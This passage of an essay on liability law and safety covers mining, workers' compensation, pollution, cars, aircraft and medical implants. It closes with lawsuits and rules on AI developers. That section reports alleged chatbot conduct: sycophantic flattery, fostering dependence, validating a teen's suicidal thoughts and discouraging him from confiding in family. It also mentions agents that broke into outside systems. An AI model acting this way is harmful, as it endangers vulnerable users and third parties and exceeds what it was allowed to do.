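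*The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities* (Veljanovski 2021) followed death rates and wages from 1873 to 1914 and found little evidence that either act changed the death rate. This test is weaker than the American ones because each act applied to the whole country at once. The study could only compare earlier years with later ones, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

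Mines were also becoming safer for other reasons. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, report that the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50 to 75 percent in the main European coal countries except Prussia. They attribute much of this decline to better safety lamps and ventilation, which reduced explosions of underground gas. An analysis of the British acts has to separate the effect of the acts from this long improvement.

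The British result also partly tests the explanation based on supervision. According to Aldrich, men in British mines worked closer together than men in American ones and were easier to supervise. British mine owners could therefore prevent accidents more cheaply, and greater liability should have produced better results than in America. The results were better in that deaths apparently didn't rise, but deaths didn't clearly fall either.

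Miners' existing protection may explain part of this. Benson (1973), in *The compensation of English coal-miners and their dependants for industrial accidents, 1860-1897*, found that English miners had a wider range of help after accidents than historians had supposed, and that this help grew mainly because miners saved more. A miner who already had some insurance would have had less reason to change his behaviour when his employer began to provide it. Veljanovski suggests another reason, that wages fell to offset the new benefits.

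### Who paid for the higher benefits

American employers expected to recover some of the cost from wages. In January 1911, while Washington State was considering its compensation law, one prominent employer predicted that the money for a proposed two-cent first-aid charge "will come from the laboring man by necessary reduction of wage scale". He said competition with neighbouring states would leave employers no choice.

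Fishback and Kantor tested this prediction in three dangerous industries. They used hourly wages in coal mining from 1911 to 1922, hourly earnings in lumber for several years between 1910 and 1923, and union wage scales in the building trades of 77 cities from 1907 to 1913. For each state and year, they calculated the benefits a worker could expect by multiplying the payment for each kind of accident by its probability. In New Jersey in 1911, this came to $8.81 a year, or 1.19 percent of average earnings. They then estimated how wages changed when expected benefits rose, controlling for skill, product prices, location and national trends.

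The table shows how many cents of hourly pay workers lost for each extra cent of expected benefits. The two columns come from two versions of the same analysis, one measuring wage changes as amounts of money and the other as percentages.

| Workers | Wage changes in money | Wage changes in percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Lumber | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Unionised building trades | None | None |
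| Coal before 1916, no union members | 2.46 | 2.57 |
| Coal before 1916, all union members | 0.49 | 1.94 |

If employers paid about 1.67 cents in premiums for each cent of expected benefits, the 1.72 cents that coal workers lost in wages covered the employers' whole cost. Lumber workers paid roughly the value of the benefits, and their employers paid the insurers' overheads. Unionised building workers seem to have gained the benefits without losing wages.

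These results weaken the claim that workers' compensation moved the cost of accidents from workers to employers. Most American workers did not belong to a union, and if coal and lumber were typical, those workers gave up much of the value of their new benefits in lower pay. Fishback and Kantor think this helps explain why many employers supported the laws.

Some of the estimates are shaky. The coal result holds up in every version, but it covers men paid by the hour, so it doesn't show what happened to the rates per ton that supposedly encouraged risk-taking. The lumber result could be due to chance when Fishback and Kantor leave out most of the control variables. When they limited the building trades data to places and years with workers' compensation, they found that wages rose by about four cents for each extra cent of benefits. Higher benefits are very unlikely to have caused such a large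 increase, so something else was probably raising union wages in the more generous states. The building data also end in 1913, soon after the first laws, and union contracts might run for two or three years.

Economists also disagree about whether wages reflect danger. Chelius found no extra pay for risk in the 1967 factories he studied. *Risk without reward*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calls extra pay for dangerous work a myth. But workers could learn about a change in legal benefits much more easily than they could learn one employer's accident rate. Wages might therefore adjust to the law even if they did not reflect each employer's safety.

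As in the simplified railroad example, employers still have a reason to prevent accidents when lower wages offset higher benefits, because wages fall at careful and careless firms alike. In Fishback and Kantor's model, an employer will normally spend more on safety when benefits rise, even if wages fall in response.

Workers may have gained even where they paid for the benefits themselves, because they could hardly buy such insurance before. Insurers could not tell careful workers from careless ones, so they limited how much coverage they sold. In 1919 the Aetna company would insure a physician for up to $10,000 against accidental death, but some coal miners for only $250. Families relied on savings instead. Fishback and Kantor examined 7,475 working-class households from 1917–19 and found that families saved $8 to $12 less a year where expected accident benefits were about $7 higher.

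### Large and small employers

Liability was changing alongside safety regulation, and large employers strongly influenced both. In 1909, factories with more than 500 workers made up less than 2 percent of establishments but employed about a quarter of the country's factory workers. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006) examined whether large employers had turned the safety laws of 1869–1930 to their own advantage.

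He found that large coal companies resisted by limiting what the laws covered, weakening enforcement, and pressing for rules that inspectors enforced more against miners than against managers. A state could have many mining laws and still do little to make owners improve their mines. In studies of coal deaths, accounting for which laws a state had passed therefore does not fully account for how well it enforced them.

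In manufacturing, by contrast, states with larger factories adopted safety regulations earlier. Reformers may have imposed the rules on big companies, but the companies may also have wanted them. A large manufacturer that already guarded its machines lost little from a law requiring guards, while smaller competitors had to buy them. In Fishback's case histories, manufacturers sometimes shaped the laws to their benefit, and states often enforced them poorly. If the states that adopted safety laws early also had large firms with good safety programmes, some of the fall in machinery deaths may have come from those programmes. Buffum's reanalysis accounted for the share of workers in large firms, which may be one reason his estimates were less certain than Chelius's.

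Fishback also discusses an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that large firms had more to gain from fighting liability in court. One lost negligence case could set a precedent for many others, so these firms had reason to spend heavily on lawyers and delay. Workers' compensation lowered the stakes of most disputes, because the parties usually argued only about how badly someone was hurt and what wage he had earned. Under negligence, employers may therefore have spent some of their liability money on winning cases instead of preventing accidents. Fishback and Kantor found little evidence of bribery, but employers and workers in nearly every state complained about the cost of the negligence system.

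Small employers had less reason to respond to the new laws because, as Aldrich notes, their premiums hardly varied with their accident rates. Fishback and Kantor note that insurers adjusted premiums for individual firms less accurately than they set rates for whole industries. A small firm might go years without a serious accident by luck alone, so an insurer could learn little from its record.

Another reason coal did worse than manufacturing is that many coal companies were small. Aldrich says they saw little payoff from a lower accident rate in an industry where safety was expensive. Insurers tried to solve this problem by inspecting mines and scoring them against an ideal mine, but an inspector could check for a first-aid team far more easily than whether each miner set his props in time. An owner whose premium did not depend on roof falls saved nothing on insurance by preventing one.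 If his men's wages had already fallen to cover the premium, the new law had also cost him little.

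## Later changes in liability for pollution, cars, aircraft and medical devices

Railroad workers and miners had a contract with the company that could hurt them, so they could at least ask for higher pay or leave. A family living next to a chemical plant has no such contract, and neither would many of the people an AI system could harm. Since the 1970s, American courts and legislatures have sometimes raised and sometimes lowered liability for pollution, car accidents, small aircraft and medical devices. Economists have used these changes to study what happens when the victims are third parties, when firms can't pay for the harm, and when victims can sue a firm's suppliers.

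### Strict liability for toxic spills

In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up the country's most contaminated sites whether or not they were careless. Most states then passed similar laws for less serious sites. Some chose strict liability and the rest relied on negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995.

Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to test whether strict liability made firms more careful. They had no data on firms' safety spending, and the records of how much each spill released had many gaps. So they counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants, about 13 per state in an average year.

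In Alberini and Austin's first estimates, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as states with negligence, after adjusting for the number of plants, the amount of hazardous waste and other differences. When they also adjusted for lasting differences between states, strict liability was still associated with about 40 percent more injuries.

The likely reason is that legislatures acted where the danger was greatest, a problem that also casts doubt on the coal-mine studies. States with more past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability. To correct for this, Alberini and Austin estimated how likely each state was to adopt it, based on past spills, the number of plants, education levels, state budgets and similar factors. They then used this predicted probability in place of the actual law. The result reversed, and strict liability was now associated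 with about half as many injuries. In a separate test of the states that had strict liability, injuries fell by about 10 percent over the first five years.

The correction is reasonable, but it needs factors that influence a state's choice of law without affecting its spills in any other way. Past spills don't meet that condition, because a state with dangerous plants last year probably still has them this year. That flaw should make strict liability look worse, so it can't explain the reduction. Education and the number of plants could bias the result in either direction. Because the estimate changes from twice as many injuries to half as many depending on the method, it supports only moderate confidence that strict liability helped.

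The state laws also differ from liability for personal injury. They mainly made firms pay for cleanup, and any compensation they required for victims usually covered only things like drinking water or temporary housing. Many of the injured people probably worked at the plants. The study therefore tests whether a large bill payable to the government makes a firm handle chemicals more carefully, which is similar but not identical to the question of liability to strangers.

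### Risky work in small firms

The benefit did not extend evenly to small firms. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small plants (fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. The pattern was reversed in states with negligence rules, where a 1 percent increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.73 percent more injuries and the number of small plants had no clear association. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, had found a similar pattern in the number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. For halogenated solvents, the liability rule made no measurable difference.

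Alberini and Austin suspect that large firms passed their dangerous work to small ones, which had less to lose. They cite Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who found that many small firms entered the most hazardous industries after employers became strictly liable for diseases caused by toxic substances at work. But the figures would look much the same if large firms had become more careful and small ones had not. In a later version of the study, Austin and Alberini (2001) reported that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to the laws, which weakens the case for a large shift. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), still links smaller firms to more releases under strict liability.

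In 1973 Allied Chemical shifted its production of Kepone, a pesticide, to a subcontractor, Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished product. Investigators soon found that both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and that Kepone dust covered the floor of the smaller company's plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

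### Parent companies after the *Bestfoods* decision

A large company can get similar protection without a subcontractor by putting a plant in a subsidiary, a legally separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary can't pay for the harm it causes, the parent usually loses only what it invested in the subsidiary. Superfund weakened this protection because it also made the "operator" of a toxic site liable, and a parent might count as the operator of its subsidiary's plant.

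Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. In seven circuits (judicial regions), courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in three of the seven, if it merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. On June 8, 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent that had not abused the corporate form was liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents in the seven circuits more protection and changed little elsewhere.

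Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of plants' toxic emissions, which companies must report to the EPA. They focused on ground pollution, which Superfund mainly targets. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and in their main comparison they matched each plant with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the decision, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parent companies had gained protection. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, so a local boom or a change in public attitudes is an unlikely cause. Pollution rose mainly at subsidiaries in weak financial condition. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

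Akey and Appel could also observe some of what the companies did to prevent pollution, and found that plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer improvements to their production processes, such as better equipment or chemical reactions that create less waste. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, did not change, and neither did output or employment. Less liability therefore seems to have reduced investment in safety without increasing production. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit rating also rose by about a quarter, perhaps because parent companies left less money in them or because the subsidiaries now faced larger cleanup bills.

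The main weakness of the pollution estimate is how it handles zeros. Nearly 85 percent of the entries, one for each chemical at each plant in each year, show no ground pollution. Since zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that this common method produces estimates that have no natural interpretation and can point in the wrong direction. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalysed 46 papers that relied on such methods. Modest changes made between 14 and 37 percent of the main estimates gain or lose statistical significance.

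Akey and Appel's pollution result held in one such test, when they added 1,000 pounds instead of one before taking logarithms. They also found an increase when they kept only the plants that had polluted the ground before the decision. The fall in process improvements doesn't depend on logarithms, because they recorded only whether a plant had made an improvement. That makes it the more reliable result, and it is also the closest to safety spending. It still comes from comparing only eleven circuits, although the pollution result held when they removed any one of them.

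Chemical companies also seem to keep their dirtiest work in subsidiaries far from the parent company. In *Sweeping it under the rug*, Lee and Bansal (2024) examined 7,400 establishments belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. Subsidiaries in these groups often own further subsidiaries, and the groups did more of their polluting work at the lower levels. According to the Strategic Management Society, one extra layer of ownership was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. The comparison does not rely on a change in the law, so other causes are possible. For example, a group might have bought an old, dirty plant along with the company that ran it.

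### Premiums that depend on the safety record

One remedy is to make firms insure themselves against harm they couldn't pay for. Texas required this of its oil and gas drillers in 2001. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A driller with little money and a bad record had to pay in advance for risks it could previously have escaped through bankruptcy.

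Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers in Texas improved their environmental record substantially and produced less. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its harm to society may have exceeded its value. Risky work therefore moved from small firms to large ones, the opposite of what Alberini and Austin suspected happened under strict liability without compulsory insurance.

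The rule worked in an industry that insurers could assess, because drilling was an old business and a firm's past performance was a reasonable guide to future damage. A firm in a new industry has no such record, so an insurer would have to either charge it about the same as its competitors or inspect it closely.

Employers have paid such premiums for longer. More recent research on workplace insurance, like research on the early workers' compensation laws, has found that financial incentives sometimes improve safety and sometimes harm it.

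The evidence for an improvement is strongest for deaths. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, by Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, compares workers' benefits with official figures on workplace deaths. Higher benefits were associated with fewer deaths, which suggests that employers' response to higher premiums outweighed any extra risks that workers took. Moore and Viscusi's estimate that deaths would be over 20 percent higher without workers' compensation is less certain. Every state had such a system by 1982, the year of their survey, so they had to extrapolate from workers with different levels of benefits to workers with none. The estimate also combines employers whose premiums closely followed their accident records with others whose premiums did not, so it is only indirect evidence for experience rating.

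Lower wages offset part of the cost of workers' compensation, as they had in the coal mines. In the same study, Moore and Viscusi found that premiums substantially overstated what the program cost employers, because wages were lower where benefits were higher. About a tenth of the wage reduction came from improved safety, since workers needed less extra pay for danger, and the rest reflected the value of the benefits themselves. A firm that had to insure against harm to people outside it could not recover the cost this way, because it does not pay them wages. It would have to raise prices, accept lower profits, do less of the risky work or make it safer.

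### No-fault insurance and traffic deaths

Starting in the 1970s, many states introduced no-fault insurance for car accidents. In a typical system, a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries no matter who caused the crash, and the law limits his right to sue the other driver. Many states also made car insurance compulsory.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Like Alberini and Austin, they used a method meant to account for states choosing their own laws. They estimated that no-fault laws, by reducing liability, raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent, and they found more deaths where more drivers had insurance. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the study, puts the increase from no-fault laws at about 10 percent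 in its summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, so the size of the effect is less certain than it would appear from either figure alone.

Drivers could take more risk by driving faster, skipping the seat belt, drinking before driving, keeping an old car without air bags, or driving more.

The finding is surprising because, as Shavell points out, drivers should worry more about being injured than about being sued. But most trips end safely, and a small change in habits across millions of drivers could raise deaths by a few percent without anyone feeling reckless.

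*On the road again*, a later study of insurance in American states from 1982 to 2006, supports the same conclusion. It links higher minimum levels of compulsory cover to higher death rates, and attributes this to some drivers having to buy more cover than they wanted and then taking less care. But legislatures could have raised the minimums for reasons connected with accidents, such as rising medical bills, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a study of a sudden change imposed from outside would be.

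### Small aircraft and the care of their owners

Strict liability for a product can also create moral hazard among its users. This is hard to test because a change in liability normally leads makers to redesign the product at the same time as users change how they handle it.

Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which Congress passed in 1994, people could no longer bring product-liability claims against the maker of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used that age limit to estimate how the exemption affected accidents. Tabarrok explains the reasoning in a Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so any change in safety had to come from the owners and pilots.

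The end of the manufacturers' liability was associated with a 13.6 percent reduction in the probability of an accident, apparently in part because owners flew somewhat less. The effect is large given that the people flying had their own lives at stake, and the victims' loss of compensation may not fully explain it. Passengers and people on the ground who could no longer sue the manufacturer might still have a claim against the owner, the pilot or the mechanic. The law may therefore have improved safety partly by concentrating liability on the people who could still prevent a crash.

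Helland and Tabarrok's study can't show whether liability had made manufacturers build safer planes. A court award over a 20-year-old aircraft can't change that aircraft's design, but the prospect of such awards might influence the design of new ones. The 13.6 percent is therefore an estimate of how owners respond, and the total effect of product liability could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

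High liability can also keep old and dangerous equipment in use. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that the liability expenses of small-aircraft manufacturers rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They conclude that this reduced sales of new planes by 90 percent, and that owners kept flying their old ones. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

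Fuel prices, high interest rates and recessions may have contributed to the fall in plane sales, along with lawsuits. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall blames a wider culture of risk aversion, of which lawsuits were one sign, according to Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022). If liability caused only half of the decline, it also caused less of the ageing of the fleet and fewer of the resulting accidents. The estimate of 25 to 35 percent covers only the effect of older planes, so any improvement in the design of new ones would offset some of it.

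### Medical implants and the suppliers who left

Makers of medical implants buy polymers, the raw materials of plastics, from other companies. When patients sued over faulty implants, their claims extended to these suppliers. Suppliers had little control over how implant makers used their materials and could hardly make the implants safer, so they withdrew from the market.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, found that the suppliers' increased liability risk led to a large fall in innovation among implant makers but did not significantly change the suppliers' own patenting of polymers. This difference makes sense if implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, because the suppliers could stop selling to implant makers and keep developing polymers for other customers, while the implant makers had no such alternative.

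The case of implant polymers is the clearest evidence that liability can drive out a supplier instead of making it more careful. Shavell's argument that strict liability usefully discourages dangerous activities does not fit well here, because a polymer company weighs its possible losses only against its own profit. The profit on a few grams of plastic could be tiny even when the implant is worth a great deal to the patient.

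This evidence is a limited guide to ordinary liability because it comes from a sudden, large increase in liability risk and measures innovation, not patients' health. Some of the lost devices might have injured people, while others might have replaced older, more dangerous ones, as new aircraft would have done.

Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that a company introduced fewer new products after patients sued it, and so did other companies selling the same type of device. Launches of other types of device did not fall, and neither did the companies' patent filings. The lawsuits seem to have affected what companies sold more than what they researched. But patients often sue because something has gone wrong with a type of device, and companies might have postponed new versions even if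 nobody had sued.

Liability can also make safer technology more profitable. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) cites syringes with retractable needles, which prevent accidental jabs, and hip implants that shed fewer particles as they wear. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to develop such products, and Shavell feared that companies would neglect this kind of research under a negligence rule. A count of all patents or all new products could hide a shift toward safer ones.

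Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* draws lessons for new technologies from medical implants and CT scanners. Like implants, many new technologies depend on suppliers of general-purpose inputs, such as data, sensors and network connections. These suppliers, like the companies that sold polymers to implant makers, may earn little from any one risky use and understand little about it.

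### Who pays and who can prevent the harm

Safety generally improved when the person or company that had to pay for an accident could also prevent it. Employers, drillers and chemical plant owners controlled the danger, but the manufacturer of a 20-year-old plane and the supplier of the plastic in an implant did not.

Workers' compensation was associated with fewer deaths in 1982, whereas no-fault car insurance was associated with more. Both systems ignore fault, but the difference in who pays explains most of this apparent conflict. Under workers' compensation, the employer pays, and it has the most control over accidents because it runs the workplace. Under no-fault car insurance, much of the cost of a careless driver's accident falls on the insurer of the person he hits.

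Compulsory insurance also had conflicting effects, improving the record of small drillers in Texas but apparently making motorists more dangerous. Insurers can probably assess a driller's wells and past spills much better than they can assess whether someone drives too fast at night. Before the Texas rule, a small driller could also escape most of its liability through bankruptcy, so having to buy insurance made accidents more expensive for it. A motorist with a house and savings had more to lose from a lawsuit, and insurance removed much of the fear of being sued.

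Even a firm that controls the danger may not respond to liability if it can avoid paying. Alberini and Austin's study of toxic spills found this problem in small independent plants, while Akey and Appel's study of *Bestfoods* found the largest increases in pollution at subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. A firm's total size is therefore a poor guide to whether liability will make it careful. The money a court can reach matters more, and a large group can decide how much to leave in the subsidiary that does the dangerous work.

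Most of the better-supported effects are modest, including 5 to 9 percent more pollution, 6 percent more traffic deaths and 13.6 percent fewer aircraft accidents. If FELA changed railroad deaths by a similar proportion, the recession of 1908 would have completely hidden the change in the national figures. But FELA's effect could have been larger, because it started from payments of a few hundred dollars, while these modern reforms altered liability that was already substantial.

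How liability affects innovation remains unsettled. The implant and aircraft studies both suggest that very high liability can shrink a market and leave people with older products, but in the later study of medical devices, companies kept up their research while launching fewer products. None of the three studies measures the full effect on safety, which would require counting both the injuries new products would have prevented and those they would have caused.

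## The liability AI developers face now, and how they have responded

As of early December 2026, no federal statute in the United States sets out when an AI developer must pay for the harm its system causes. Injured people sue under state negligence and product-liability law, and few appeals courts have considered how either applies to a chatbot. By contrast, the European Union's new product-liability law expressly includes software and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026.

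### What a plaintiff must prove in the United States

In a negligence case against an AI developer, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused a loss. Product liability depends on the product rather than the developer's conduct. The plaintiff must show that the product departed from its intended design, that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger.

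Suits over chatbots mostly allege bad design and missing warnings. In November 2025 lawyers for eight plaintiffs asked California's courts to handle their cases against OpenAI together. Their memorandum, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features of ChatGPT that they consider defects, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery that affirms whatever the user feels, and a tendency to prolong conversations.

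Product liability for design defects is often close to negligence, although lawyers call it "strict". Courts in many states ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is nearly the economic test of due care. California's rules are more favorable to plaintiffs. They can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

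A safer design is harder to identify for an AI model than for a railroad coupler. Retraining a model changes its behaviour in millions of conversations at once, and a version that refused to discuss suicide at all might fail people whom a conversation would have helped. The obvious evidence that a safer design was possible is a safeguard the developer added later. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use such improvements to prove negligence or a defect, because allowing it could discourage companies from making improvements. California's courts exclude this evidence in negligence claims but have allowed it in strict product-liability claims. A developer sued there therefore has a small legal reason to delay a fix, though the prospect of more injuries and lawsuits is presumably a stronger reason not to delay.

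### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical things. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating what they picked. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one if it fails to work. A chatbot is software that produces text, so it resembles both.

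*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on AI developers' liability. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional personalities. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge held the app to be a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

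That distinction can be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app. Flattery is harder to classify, because the developer trains the model to flatter but the harm comes from the model's words.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, pointing out that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The judge said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive such speech, so the defence survived in part. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

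No higher court will resolve the disagreement in this case. ABC 17 News reported that a court filing on January 7, 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The 2025 order therefore remains one trial judge's view at an early stage, when she had to assume that the alleged facts were true, and other courts don't have to follow it.

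Her order also let the claims against Google proceed, based on its alleged role in helping develop the technology. A supplier to an AI company may therefore face the kind of risk that drove polymer makers out of the implant market.

### Causation, misuse and terms of service

*Raine v. OpenAI* tests the defences that would apply even if every court accepted that a chatbot is a product. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco on August 26. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says the complaint alleges that the model made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

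OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its formal answer, quoted by PC Gamer, it blames his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI also says that he broke its terms of service and ignored the chatbot's repeated suggestions to seek help, and it cites a limit on its liability, Asianet Newsable reports. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said OpenAI had ignored the claim that it rushed the model to market.

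These defences resemble those railroads used before 1908. Blaming the victim's misuse is similar to contributory negligence, and relying on terms of service resembles both assumption of risk and the contracts that FELA voided. The defences are weaker now. California uses comparative negligence, and misuse is a complete defence only if the maker couldn't have foreseen it. A distressed teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide seems easy to foresee. Minors in California can also cancel most contracts they make, including terms of service.

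Causation is the more serious obstacle. Courts have often treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. A plaintiff also has to show that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. The chat logs help because they record what the model wrote and when, and a railroad worker's widow had nothing comparable. But the logs don't show what else was happening in the user's life, or what the user would have done without the chatbot.

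*Raine* has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy put it and eleven other ChatGPT cases under one judge, over the Raine family's objection, and paused them until that judge was appointed. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither *Garcia* nor *Raine* has produced a verdict, so nobody knows what a jury would award. The nearest guide is the social media litigation in New Mexico and California, where juries and courts found large platforms liable for harm to minors in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

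### Victims who never used the chatbot

Some of the people allegedly harmed were third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their estates have brought separate suits against OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over Soelberg's suicide while the state suit over his mother's death proceeded, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Adams had not accepted any terms of service, so OpenAI can't use them as a defence against her estate.

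But a third party has more trouble proving that the developer owed them a duty of care. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American courts have usually been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. A developer that has seen a user's violent messages and reviewed the account has a weaker defense than one that has seen nothing. That could give developers a reason not to look, as the fellow-servant rule did for railroads.

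### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, feeding delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

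A deception claim avoids some of the problems in *Raine* because the state has to prove only that OpenAI misled people, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The state can also seek penalties and court orders, which private plaintiffs often can't. But a company can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, which is much cheaper than reducing it by making the product safer.

The complaints also cite OpenAI's disclosures about agents that broke into outside systems, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tested the agents. Publishing an incident can therefore help a future plaintiff, and FELA creates a similar problem for railroads.

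### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which did not say whether software was a product. Developers can't rely on the 1985 directive for long, because a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, brings a product under the new rules.

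The directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

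Several provisions address the difficulties that American plaintiffs face:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.
- Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.
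- Contracts can't exclude or limit liability to the victim, though the victim's own fault can reduce the payment.

The directive still stops short of full strict liability, since a maker owes nothing for harm caused by a product without a defect. Developers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. It could be a large exception for models whose behaviour surprises even their developers, but it won't cover failures that researchers have already documented. The directive also excludes information as such, so European courts may have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, much as Judge Conway did.

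Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for purely financial losses. A company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent broke into its computers. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a developer's or user's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each of the 27 member states therefore still applies its own rules to negligence claims. The withdrawal matters most for harms that the product directive does not cover, such as discrimination or a company's financial losses.

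National courts are already applying older law. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users know to check what an AI writes. This reasoning makes the company responsible for the text as if its employees had written it, whether or not software is a product.

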